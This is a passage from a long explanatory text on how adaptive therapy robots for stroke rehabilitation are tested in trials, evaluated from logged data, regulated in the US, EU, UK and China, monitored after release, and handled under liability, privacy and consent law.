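Before a therapist lets a robot choose between 8 and 12 repetitions, someone should have checked that it chooses well. This check involves four questions, and a good answer to one is little evidence of a good answer to the others.

| Question | How to test it | How a robot can pass and still not help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the estimate accurate? | Compare it with a reference label in new patients | Every estimate leads to the same rest |
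| Does the robot act on it correctly? | Feed it known states and check what it does | It follows a bad rule perfectly |
| Does the training change? | Compare training logs with and without adaptation | The patient does more of an exercise she doesn't need |
| Does the patient recover better? | Compare unassisted clinical scores in a randomised trial | The score improves, but she still can't dress herself |

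HemiBot, for example, moved all 16 healthy volunteers to the right difficulty level. This result answers the second question for a few scripted performances and leaves the other three open.

### Five stages of testing

Developers usually start where a mistake can't hurt anyone and bring in patients later.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on recorded sessions | How accurate the estimates are, and what the new software would have chosen | How the patient would have responded to that choice |
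| Simulated patients | How a policy behaves over thousands of sessions | Any response the programmer left out |
| Healthy volunteers | Whether the forces, timing and stops work on a living arm | How weak or stiff muscles respond |
| Supervised patients | Whether patients tolerate the training and how often staff step in | Whether they would have improved as much without it |
| Randomised trial | Whether one programme leads to better recovery than another | Which part of the programme caused the difference, if the groups differ in several ways |

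A simulator is a weak test of a policy if the developer also used it to train that policy, as Bettosi and colleagues did. A second simulator built on different assumptions is a stricter test.

The first patients should train with a therapist beside them who can override the robot, and the log should record each override. Small groups can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If 20 patients finish without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 14%.

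### Judging a new policy on old data

Clinics may have years of session logs. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how a new policy would have performed. This is difficult because the logs record only what happened after the choices the old policy made.

Suppose the old policy chose at random, asking for 8 repetitions in 80 sets and 10 repetitions in 20. On a score from 0 to 1 for completion and comfort, the sets of 8 averaged 0.6 and the sets of 10 averaged 0.7, so the old policy's average was 0.62. The new policy would choose 8 and 10 equally often. The developer gives each recorded set a weight:

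weight = new policy's probability of that choice ÷ old policy's probability of it

Sets of 8 get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and sets of 10 get 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The estimate for the new policy is (80 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.7) ÷ 100 = 0.65. It depends heavily on the 20 sets of 10, so the 100 recorded sets provide only about as much information as 64 sets collected under the new policy.

If the new policy would sometimes prescribe 12 repetitions, this weighting fails, because it requires dividing by the old policy's probability of prescribing 12, which was zero. No other weighting would help, because the log contains no sets of 12. A model could extend the trend from 8 and 10 and predict a score of 0.8, but that prediction could be wrong, since the patient's shoulder might start to hurt at the eleventh repetition.

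Many therapy robots make almost every choice by a fixed rule, which does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. If a robot always brings the target closer after two misses, its log can't show what would happen if the target stayed where it was then.

Evaluating whole sessions is harder still, because the weights for each choice are multiplied together. If the old policy picked at random between two options before each of 18 sets, and the new policy always picks one particular option, only about one recorded session in 262,144 would match the new policy throughout.

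Logs of therapists' choices have a different flaw. A therapist may have asked for 10 repetitions only when a patient looked fresh, and the log doesn't record that. Part of the 0.7 is then due to the patients being fresh, and a policy that asks everyone for 10 will do worse than the estimate.

Before collecting any data, a developer can plan for using it to test new policies. The robot should record each choice and the probability of making it. In a small share of sets, it can choose at random between options that the therapist considers equally suitable. Even then, the recorded score usually measures how a set went rather than whether the patient recovered, so recorded data are better for ruling out a poor policy than for showing that a policy is good.

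### The RATULS trial

RATULS, a British trial in four NHS centres, is the best-known test of an arm robot against other care. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, report on 770 people with moderate or severe loss of arm function, who joined between one week and five years after a first stroke. Their average age was 61, and their average ARAT score was 8.4 out of 57.

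The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group trained on the commercial version of MIT-MANUS, with modules for the shoulder and elbow, the wrist and the hand. The second had enhanced therapy, in which they practised everyday tasks to reach goals they had helped choose. Both groups trained for 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of their usual care, and the same staff delivered both programmes. The third group had usual care alone.

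The main outcome was "success" on the ARAT after three months. Someone who started at 0 to 7 points had to gain at least 3, and someone who started at 20 to 39 had to gain at least 6, with intermediate thresholds for starting scores in between.

| | Robot | Enhanced therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAT success at 3 months | 103 of 232 (44%) | 118 of 234 (50%) | 85 of 203 (42%) |
| ARAT success at 6 months | 103 of 221 (47%) | 118 of 218 (54%) | 81 of 185 (44%) |
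| Average Fugl-Meyer arm score, start and 3 months | 18.0 and 26.2 | 18.2 and 27.1 | 18.2 and 24.2 |
| People with a serious adverse event | 39 of 257 (15%) | 33 of 259 (13%) | 20 of 254 (8%) |
| Average cost over 6 months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but the trial doesn't prove that the robot has no effect. The margin of error for the comparison between the robot and usual care is compatible with a success rate of about 34% to 59% in the robot group.

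The robot reduced impairment. After adjustment for starting scores and other factors, patients who trained with it scored 2.8 points higher on the Fugl-Meyer than usual-care patients at three months and 2.5 points higher at six. These differences are smaller than the smallest change that matters to patients, which Rodgers and colleagues cite as 4 points soon after a stroke and 5.25 points in the chronic stage. The gains did not carry over to arm function or daily activities, and the robot group did slightly worse than the enhanced-therapy group on two measures of daily activities at three months.

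Rodgers and colleagues suggest several reasons. The robot programme included no gripping or pinching. Patients may not have seen the movements as meaningful, and staff may not have given them enough guidance on using their gains at home. Many daily tasks, such as making a sandwich, need both hands, but the robot trained one arm.

The usual-care group's average Fugl-Meyer score rose by 6 points in three months, and the robot group's rose by about 8. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the robot with the robot group's entire gain.

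There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. By three months, 20% of the usual-care group had dropped out or missed the assessment, compared with 10% in each of the other groups, and most of those who withdrew did so because they were disappointed with their group. The assessors were not supposed to know which treatment each patient had received, but they found out for 21% of patients in the robot group and 12% in the usual-care group.

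The robot group had more serious adverse events, but the researchers judged that the training had caused none of them. They think staff heard about more events in the treatment groups because staff saw those patients three times a week. As an example, they cite six of the 43 events in the robot group, which led to neither a hospital stay nor a death.

The robot was poor value for money. Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so a person can gain at most 0.5 in six months. Fernandez-Garcia, Ternent and colleagues (2021), in *Economic evaluation of robot-assisted training versus an enhanced upper limb therapy programme*, reported averages of 0.21 for both the robot and usual-care groups and 0.23 for enhanced therapy. The robot cost about £1,600 more per person than usual care, with no measurable gain in QALYs. Enhanced therapy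 cost £74,100 for each extra QALY, far above the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS is usually willing to pay.

Much of the cost of robot-assisted training depends on staffing. The analysis assumed one member of staff per patient for the whole session, so the robot saved no labour. An earlier American trial, VA Robotics, assumed that two patients trained at once. Its robot programme cost $5,152 per person, compared with $7,382 for therapist-led training designed to be equally intensive.

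### What RATULS can say about adaptation

The RATULS robot was adaptive. *Robot Assisted Training for the Upper Limb after Stroke (RATULS)*, the trial protocol by Rodgers, Shaw and colleagues (2017), describes three blocks of training. For the first two weeks, the robot moved the patient's arm rhythmically from target to target. For the next six, it let the patient try first and helped only if they couldn't reach the target. The last four weeks worked the same way but added the hand module. Staff aimed for more than 700 movements a session. The software adjusted the robot's power and the way movements started to suit each patient's performance, but the order and length of the blocks were the same for nearly everyone.

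No group trained on the same robot with the adaptation switched off. Compared with usual care, the robot group had a machine, about 23 extra hours of practice, on-screen feedback and regular attention from staff, as well as adaptive help. If the robot group had done better, it would have been impossible to tell which of these was responsible. The disappointing result is just as hard to attribute to the adaptation, because adaptive help may have been better than fixed help without making up for the missing grip practice. Isolating the effect of adaptation would have required a fourth group with the same robot, targets and minutes but constant assistance.

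### RATULS and the pooled evidence

*Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, a 2026 review of 21 meta-analyses by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, is more favourable. It found that robots improved arm movement more than conventional therapy did, but gave no clear advantage in daily activities. The gains usually shrank or disappeared more than 12 weeks after training ended.

The review's total of 535 trials counts many trials more than once, because its meta-analyses overlap and draw on 310 different studies. The evidence on daily activities is also weaker than the review's table suggests. The table lists three of six meta-analyses as significantly favouring robots, but the confidence interval for one of those three includes zero.

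RATULS fits this picture better than its reputation suggests, since its robot group also improved in impairment but not in daily life. Some of the apparent conflict comes from how outcomes are labelled. A 2018 Cochrane review of 45 trials reported that robots improved "arm function", but Rodgers and colleagues point out that those trials most often used the Fugl-Meyer, a test of impairment.

The size of the effect also depends on what the other group did. *Upper limb robotic rehabilitation following stroke* (Boardsworth, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of trials in which both groups received the same amount of therapy, found that robotic training had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations in what patients could do with the arm. Given the spread of ARAT scores in RATULS, that would be just under 3 points, about half the difference researchers usually consider important.

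A weak comparison can make the effect look much larger. EMJ's *Integrated Robot Rehabilitation Supports Motor Recovery After Stroke* summarises a 2026 trial with 30 patients in which the robot group's average Fugl-Meyer score rose from 33.6 to 37.5, while the control group's rose from 25.7 to 25.9. The control group did cognitive exercises on paper, so the trial shows only that training the arm improved its function. The groups also started about 8 points apart.

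Newer trials match training time between groups more carefully but still compare a robot with a therapist. In *Benefits of Robot-Assisted Upper-Limb Rehabilitation from the Subacute Stage after a Stroke*, one group had an hour of robot training and half an hour of occupational therapy a day, and the other had 90 minutes of conventional therapy. The protocol for *Effectiveness of a Structured Robot-Assisted Ankle-Foot Sensorimotor Training Program Versus Manual Training*, published in September 2026, compares robot-assisted training with manual training by a physiotherapist. The manual group won't receive virtual reality or automated control, so the trial will test the combined effect of these and the robot.

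### Adaptive against fixed training on the same robot

Researchers have long suspected that adaptive help works better. A 2006 pilot trial, *Robot-assisted reaching exercise promotes arm movement recovery in chronic hemiparetic stroke*, mentions the hypothesis. Three years later, *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* found only a few studies that compared control strategies.

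Few randomised trials have yet tested the adaptation itself. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, an October 2026 meta-analysis, looked for randomised trials in which both groups used the same robot for the same time and only the help it gave differed. It found 13 trials, with 369 people in total. Most compared help with no help, or more help with less. Only two compared assist-as-needed control with a simpler form of robotic help.

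*Robot-assisted reach training with an active assistant protocol* (Cho and Song, 2019) is the more encouraging trial. In it, 38 people with chronic stroke and mild impairment practised reaching for 40 minutes, three times a week for six weeks. Half received help as needed and half received constant guidance. The as-needed group gained 4 points on the Fugl-Meyer and the constant-guidance group gained 2, a significant difference, and the as-needed group also did better on tests of function. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives the trial 8 out of 10 because the patients and therapists knew who was getting which treatment. The 2-point difference between the groups is less than half of the 5.25-point gain that matters to people with chronic stroke.

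The other trial, *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* (Frullo, Elinger and colleagues, 2017), found no clinical difference between the two groups. Both had ten 90-minute sessions with an exoskeleton that trains the elbow and wrist. In the adaptive group, the software estimated how much force the patient was producing and adjusted both the help and the time allowed for each movement. In the other group, the patient had to push past a set force, and the robot then completed the movement.

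The adaptive software worked as designed. Over the sessions, it gave less help in all three wrist movements but not at the elbow, and shortened the time allowed at the elbow and in one wrist movement. Both groups increased their repetitions at similar rates over the weeks. In unassisted tests, the adaptive group's movements became smoother and steadier, but its advantage over the other group was clear in only one of the four joint movements. Neither group's ARAT score improved significantly.

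That null result is weak evidence. The team needed 24 patients, recruited 17 and could analyse the clinical scores of 13. The comparison group's training wasn't really fixed, because a therapist reset the force threshold and time limit at each session according to how tired the patient seemed. The trial therefore compared a program's adjustments with a therapist's, which is useful but doesn't show whether adaptive training works better than fixed training. Frullo and colleagues describe the study as an early-stage pilot.

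Other trials in the meta-analysis test parts of the same idea. The table gives average gains on the Fugl-Meyer.

| What differed between the groups | Patients | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Help as needed or constant guidance (Cho and Song) | 38 | 4.0 or 2.0 |
| Help when brain signals showed an intention to move, or help unrelated to intention | 30 | 3.4 or 0.35, on a 54-point version |
| The same comparison in another trial | 74 | 4.7 or 2.7, not significant |
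| Enough help to succeed 82% of the time, or 55% | 30 | 2.7 or 2.2, not significant |
| Help in every session, or in half of them | 13 | 9.1 or 5.8 |

Many robots aim for a success rate of about 70% or 80%, but the comparison of success rates doesn't support any particular figure. The target may still matter, since a trial of 30 patients couldn't reveal a small difference. The results of the last trial also favour more help, with ARAT gains of 5.3 points against 2.8. But according to *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy*, one group averaged 14 months since the stroke and the other 58.

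Nine of the 13 trials reported enough data to pool, and their pooled result favours the experimental form of assistance by 0.43 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.86, and the reviewers rate the certainty as low. Much of the effect comes from two small trials, one with 13 patients and the brain-signal trial with 30. Pooling the other seven from the figures in the review gives about 0.17, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.45.

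Such trials are hard to combine because researchers use the same labels for different things. Alvaro and colleagues found at least three meanings of "as-needed": a robot that switches between training modes, one that steps in only when the patient gets stuck, and one that always helps but by varying amounts. The term "AI" is no clearer. In *AI-integrated EMG-driven robot hand*, a trial with 20 people with chronic stroke, the AI recognised from muscle signals whether patients wanted to open or close the hand. The control group's fingers were moved passively, so the two groups differed in effort as well as in software. A robot hand triggered by a simple threshold in muscle activity would have been a fairer control.

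Randomised comparisons of adaptive and fixed versions at equal dose are harder to find for coaching robots. The Bogotá heart clinic's personalised robot came closest, but the patients who used it started more than two years after the others. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* (Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's main comparison, which was between a robot and the ordinary programme. CARESSER, the robot for people with mild dementia, was compared with a therapist. None of these studies can show whether learning about the patient makes a coach more effective.

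A fair test of adaptation would give the adaptive and control groups the same robot, voice, exercises and training time. The control group could train at a setting the therapist chose on the first day, or follow the settings the robot had chosen for someone in the adaptive group. The second option, called a yoked control, gives both groups the same amount of variety and progression, but only the adaptive group's training responds to the person doing it. Patients needn't know which version they have, which is rarely possible in trials that compare a robot with a therapist.

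### How many patients a trial needs

Such a trial has to be large because the likely difference is small. For a success rate, the number of patients per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%:

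n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

If 15% of patients drop out, the trial has to recruit about 453 per group, or 906 in all, which is more than RATULS recruited for three groups. RATULS was designed to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, which needed only 216 patients per group, even with a stricter limit on false positives to allow for its three comparisons. It was too small to confirm the 6-point and 8-point differences it found.

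Adaptive training may beat fixed training on the same robot by less than 10 percentage points, because both groups get practice. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 patients per group, and a trial that large is unlikely for a single device.

A trial that compares patients' scores needs fewer people than one that records only whether each patient succeeded. If the gains vary as little as in Cho and Song's trial, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, 27 patients per group are enough to detect a 2-point difference. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the trial needs about 106 per group. Gains would probably vary more in a mixed group of patients than in Cho and Song's, who were all mildly impaired.

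Adjusting for each patient's starting score makes a trial's results much more precise. In RATULS, adjusting for starting score, time since stroke and centre narrowed the confidence interval for the difference in ARAT scores between the robot and usual-care groups from 9.0 points wide to 4.8. Without adjustment, the trial would have needed about three and a half times as many patients for the same precision. Adjusting for starting score requires only a test on the first day, which the robot needs anyway.

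### Testing one patient at a time

A clinic that can't recruit hundreds of people can still test some effects by comparing each patient with herself. In a single-patient crossover trial, often called an N-of-1 trial, the patient does some training sessions with adaptation and some without, in random order. Wolbrecht and colleagues tested their forgetting term in a similar way.

One way to test the adaptation is to arrange a patient's 12 sessions in six pairs and toss a coin to decide which session of each pair is adaptive. Pairing keeps the two conditions close together in time, so that steady recovery doesn't favour whichever comes later. If one version did better in all six pairs, the result would be fairly convincing, because the probability of either version doing so by chance alone is 1 in 32.

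Switching a patient between adaptive and fixed sessions works for effects that appear and fade quickly, such as effort, comfort or the share of movements she makes without help. It works badly for recovery, because what she learns in an adaptive session stays with her in the next fixed one, and nobody can return her arm to its earlier state. A partial solution is to assign the two versions to different movements, for instance adaptive training for reaching up and fixed training for reaching across, and to test both movements without help every week. If practice at one movement improves the other, the comparison will understate the difference between the versions.

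A further step is to randomise individual decisions. Before each set, the robot picks at random between the adaptive choice and the standard one, both within the therapist's range. With hundreds of decisions per patient, researchers can precisely estimate the effect on the next set or two. The robot logs the probability of each choice, which researchers need to evaluate the adaptation later from recorded data. Pooling results from 20 or 30 patients also shows how much the benefit differs between people, which is hard to learn from an ordinary trial.

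### Reporting a trial of a learning robot

Many published trials of robotic help omit details needed to repeat them. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* found incomplete descriptions of force levels, repetitions, rest periods and how the help progressed, which make up the treatment when the robot is adaptive.

Several checklists exist to prevent incomplete reporting. SPIRIT covers trial protocols, CONSORT covers the results of randomised trials, and TIDieR covers descriptions of the treatment. The RATULS protocol followed SPIRIT and TIDieR, so readers can tell exactly what the robot did in each block. Two extensions from 2020, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, add items for trials of AI systems, including the software version, how it handled poor or missing input, how people used its output, and what errors it made. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the small supervised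 studies that come before a trial.

These guidelines suit software that stays the same throughout the trial. If the policy keeps learning, the last patient may receive a different treatment from the first, and the average result would describe neither treatment. The simplest solution is to freeze the learning rule and let only each patient's settings change. If the developer must update the software during the trial, the paper should give the date and report results from before and after the update separately.

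The report should also include the help each patient received in every session, how often the fixed limits cut back the robot's choices, and how often therapists overruled it. If therapists overruled half of the robot's choices, the trial tested their decisions as much as the robot's.

Registering a trial before recruitment makes it harder to choose the most favourable outcome afterwards. RATULS was on a public register six months before its first patient joined. Frullo and colleagues registered their trial retrospectively, but they did report a null result on the ARAT, the outcome they had used to calculate their sample size.

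## Getting approval, controlling later changes and protecting health data

Before selling an adaptive robot, the manufacturer has to work out which laws cover it. That depends more on what the manufacturer claims the robot does than on how it works.

### Companion or medical device

Intuition Robotics sells ElliQ to older people as a companion, so no regulator has to review it before sale. The ReWalk ReStore, a soft motorised suit that helps stroke patients move the ankle, is sold for gait training, and its maker needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2019.

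US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against other low-risk wellness products. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from January, gives examples on each side of the line. Applied to a home coaching robot, they suggest the following:

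| What the robot tells its user | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "You walked less this week than last." | Wellness |
| "Regular exercise may help you live well with type 2 diabetes." | Wellness, because doctors widely accept the link |
| "This is outside your usual range. A health professional may be able to help." | Wellness, if it names no disease and does not turn into continuing alerts |
| "Your blood pressure is 150 over 95." | Wellness only if the maker has validated the values and claims no medical use |
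| "Your reading is abnormal." | Medical device |
| "You show signs of depression." | Medical device |
| "These exercises will restore the arm your stroke weakened." | Medical device |

The same sensor and model can therefore count as a medical device or not. If a companion robot measures slower speech and its developer advertises "early detection of dementia", the robot becomes a device, even though its software has not changed. The FDA looks at advertising and on-screen text as well as the label.

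The wellness policy excludes products that could be unsafe without specific controls, whatever their makers claim. The FDA advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type. It has regulated powered leg exoskeletons since 2014, so the policy probably would not cover a motorised leg brace for patients, even if the maker mentioned only fitness.

A separate exemption covers some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses sensor signals. A program that estimates Fugl-Meyer scores from motion sensors is therefore still a device. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that the FDA is more likely to treat software as a device if clinicians can't see how it works.

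### Routes through the FDA

The FDA has three main routes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

The first ReWalk exoskeleton went through the FDA's De Novo route in 2014. The FDA put powered exoskeletons in its middle risk class and set conditions for them, including clinical testing and a training programme for users. The ReStore could then use the 510(k) route. A robot that learns can also use the 510(k) route, unless its learning raises safety questions that the older device it is compared with did not.

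### The EU device rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, also defines medical devices by the purpose their maker intends. It covers products, including software, meant to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability. Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of increasing risk. Those in class IIa or higher need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

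A motorised arm usually falls into class IIa, or IIb if the energy it applies could be hazardous. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so a coaching robot that estimates impairment and picks exercises will normally need assessment by a notified body, even though it never touches the patient.

Rule 22 matters to developers of adaptive robots because it puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in some closed-loop systems. Adding help when a reach falls short probably doesn't count as diagnosis, but estimating heart strain and setting the training from it might, so developers should ask a notified body before building that feature.

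### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, human oversight and automatic logs. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these requirements and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A manufacturer could argue that a repetition planner only optimises training, but this would not be very convincing if the planner can overwork a heart patient.

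| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already covers them |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition |
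| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices |

The December 2027 date matters for companion robots because a robot that infers sadness from a person's face or voice may be high-risk even if no device law covers it. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions under the Act.

A model already on sale when the requirements take effect can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. An adaptive robot that gets regular software updates may lose this exemption quickly. Manufacturers also have little guidance so far on meeting the requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI has appeared, and it covers quality management.

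The rules could still change, because the Commission's proposal to simplify device law would take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements. The Council and Parliament decided against a separate Commission plan to do the same in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The German Medical Association (2026) wants that part of the proposal deleted, or the AI requirements written into the Medical Device Regulation instead. Parliament planned to vote on the proposal in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

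### The UK and China

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These regulations follow an older EU scheme that puts much stand-alone software in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves. Under legislation from 2023, devices that meet the current EU regulation can also be sold in Great Britain until 30 June 2030. Northern Ireland applies EU device law, so the reform described in the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* would probably apply there too.

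China sorts devices into three classes. Manufacturers register class II devices with provincial authorities and class III devices with the national regulator. Under review guidelines from 2022, changing an AI device's algorithm counts as a major change, but retraining the same algorithm on new data does so only if the test results change significantly.

### One patient's settings and everyone's software

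A robot that raises a patient's target from 8 repetitions to 11, within the range her therapist set, is working as approved if the manufacturer tested the whole range. Changing the rule that picks the target is a change to the device.

| What changes | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's setting | The target rises from 8 to 11 within the approved range | Normal use, which the robot logs |
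| The rule for one patient | The robot retrains its policy on her sessions | A software change on one robot, which needs approval in advance |
| The rule for everyone | The developer retrains the policy on 2,000 patients | A new version, tested before release |
| The limits or purpose | The robot exceeds the therapist's range, or starts treating children | A new application |

In the US, a predetermined change control plan can cover the two middle rows. The manufacturer submits it with the original application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes later without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the changes, sets out how they will be developed, tested and released, and assesses their benefits and risks. It must also make clear whether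 updates are automatic and whether every robot gets the same one. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a change that falls outside it or fails its tests. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how the agency reviews plans in all three routes to market.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, though the notified body may still have to approve them under the Medical Device Regulation. The UK has no equivalent in law, but in 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on principles for such plans. The plans should be narrow, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users.

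### An example change plan

Suppose a coaching robot for stroke patients picks a repetition target within the range each therapist sets, and the developer wants to retrain the policy twice a year. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Permitted | New weights for the same policy, with the same inputs and patient group |
| Not permitted | New inputs, higher caps, new conditions, or targets outside the therapist's range |
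| Test data | 400 patients from at least six clinics whose data never enter training, 80 of them severely impaired |
| Pass marks | At most 2 percentage points more excessive targets than the old version, allowing for the margin of error, and at most 3 points more in any group |
| Release | 5% of robots for four weeks, then the rest |
| Rollback | Automatic return to the old version if too many sessions stop because of pain |
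| Notice | Two weeks' warning to clinics, with results for each patient group, and a plain message to patients |

A target counts as excessive here if it is at least two repetitions more than the patient could do, so the test recordings must include sets in which patients continued until they chose to stop.

Suppose that, among 400 patients, only the new version sets an excessive target for 12 and only the old version does so for 16. The new version is better by 4 patients, or 1 percentage point. With the margin of error, it could be anywhere from 3.6 points better to 1.6 points worse, so it passes the overall test. Among the 80 severely impaired patients, however, the new version is worse for 6 and better for 2, or 5 points worse, so it fails for this group. The difference could be chance, since it rests on only eight patients, but the developer should still hold the release and collect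 more data on severe impairment.

The first 5% of robots provide a second check. If pain normally stops 2% of sessions, it should stop about 10 of the first 500. A rule that triggers a rollback at 18 or more would do so by chance in roughly one release in 70 and would detect a doubling of the pain rate about 70% of the time. These figures assume that sessions are independent, which is optimistic when the same patients return every week. Monitoring has to continue after the full release because the rule will miss some of these increases.

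A rollback has to restore each patient's settings as well as the software, because otherwise the old policy would start from estimates that the faulty version stored.

### Monitoring after release

The log should record enough to reconstruct each decision: the software version, the inputs, the target the robot proposed, the target the patient received, and the therapist's range at the time. If a language model scores the patient's answers, the log should also record that model's version. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems, such as clinics, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Injury claims can arrive years later, so the manufacturer will probably want to keep a summary for longer.

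Software can get worse without anyone changing it, because the patients, sensors or clinics change. This is called drift, and some signs of it show up within days, long before clinical scores would reveal it.

| Signal | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Heart rates jump by 5 beats for all patients on the same date | New firmware in the sensor strap |
| Missing answers double in one region | A speech recogniser that handles the local accent badly |
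| Therapists at one clinic overrule the robot much more often | New staff, or patients unlike those in the training data |
| Average targets rise while unassisted tests stay flat | The policy is overestimating what patients can do |
| Abstentions fall sharply after an update | The model has become overconfident |

Manufacturers also have to report serious harm to regulators. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

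| | US | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Urgent danger to others | 5 working days | 2 days |

US manufacturers must also report a malfunction that injured nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. In the EU, the 10-day limit also applies to an unexpected serious decline in someone's health. Manufacturers there must also report a significant rise in minor incidents. For a robot that repeatedly raises the training load, a steady increase in skin abrasions could count as such a rise even if no single abrasion is serious.

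### Who is liable

Suppose a patient tears a shoulder tendon on her twelfth repetition. If her therapist approved 12 repetitions without checking an old injury, the clinic may be at fault. If the approved maximum was 10 and the software ignored it, the manufacturer is probably at fault. If the clinic had put off an update that would have fixed the problem, both may share the blame. Without a log of the approved range, the software version and any overrides, nobody could tell these cases apart.

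Directive 2024/2853 makes EU product liability rules stricter for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each country has to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update it controls. If a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove the defect, a court can presume the defect.

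In the US, injured patients mostly sue under state law. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks many such claims against devices with premarket approval, but 510(k) clearance generally gives manufacturers much less protection. Most therapy robots reach the market through 510(k) or De Novo, so their makers cannot rely on the FDA's decision as a defence.

### Inferences as health data

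The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The EU's highest court has held that this protection extends to data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, even if the inference is wrong. If a robot wrongly infers that its owner is depressed, the inference is therefore still health data, and the owner should be able to see it and have it corrected. These rules can apply even to a companion robot that medical device law does not cover.

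In the US, legal protection for health data depends on who holds it. The health privacy law HIPAA covers clinics, insurers and the companies that work for them, but usually not a company that sells a robot directly to a consumer. Some states protect some of the data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, for example, explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data.

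Testing for bias also requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets developers process such data to find and correct bias if no other data would work, but they must delete it afterwards.

### Recording at home

A camera in a living room also records visitors, carers and children who have not agreed to it. The best protection is to collect less. The robot can compute joint positions on the device, delete the video within seconds and send only the positions to the clinic. It should record only during sessions, and it should have a light that shows when the camera is on and a shutter the user can close by hand. Microphones need the same care, because some US states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded.

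### Consent and cognitive impairment

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it up or communicating a choice. A patient may be able to agree to arm exercises but unable to weigh up the reuse of their recordings for product development. A patient with aphasia may have full capacity and need only pictures and more time.

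Asking for consent in separate questions works better than using one long form. The clinic can ask about the therapy, about sharing results with family, and about using recordings to train future software. Refusing either of the last two should not affect treatment. Staff should ask again every few months, at the time of day when the patient is most alert. If someone with legal authority, such as a person holding power of attorney, decides for the patient, the robot should still stop when the patient objects.

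The robot's own data may give reason to review a user's consent. If a companion robot records a user asking the same question ten times a morning, up from once a morning last year, a person should check whether she still understands what she agreed to.

### Insurers

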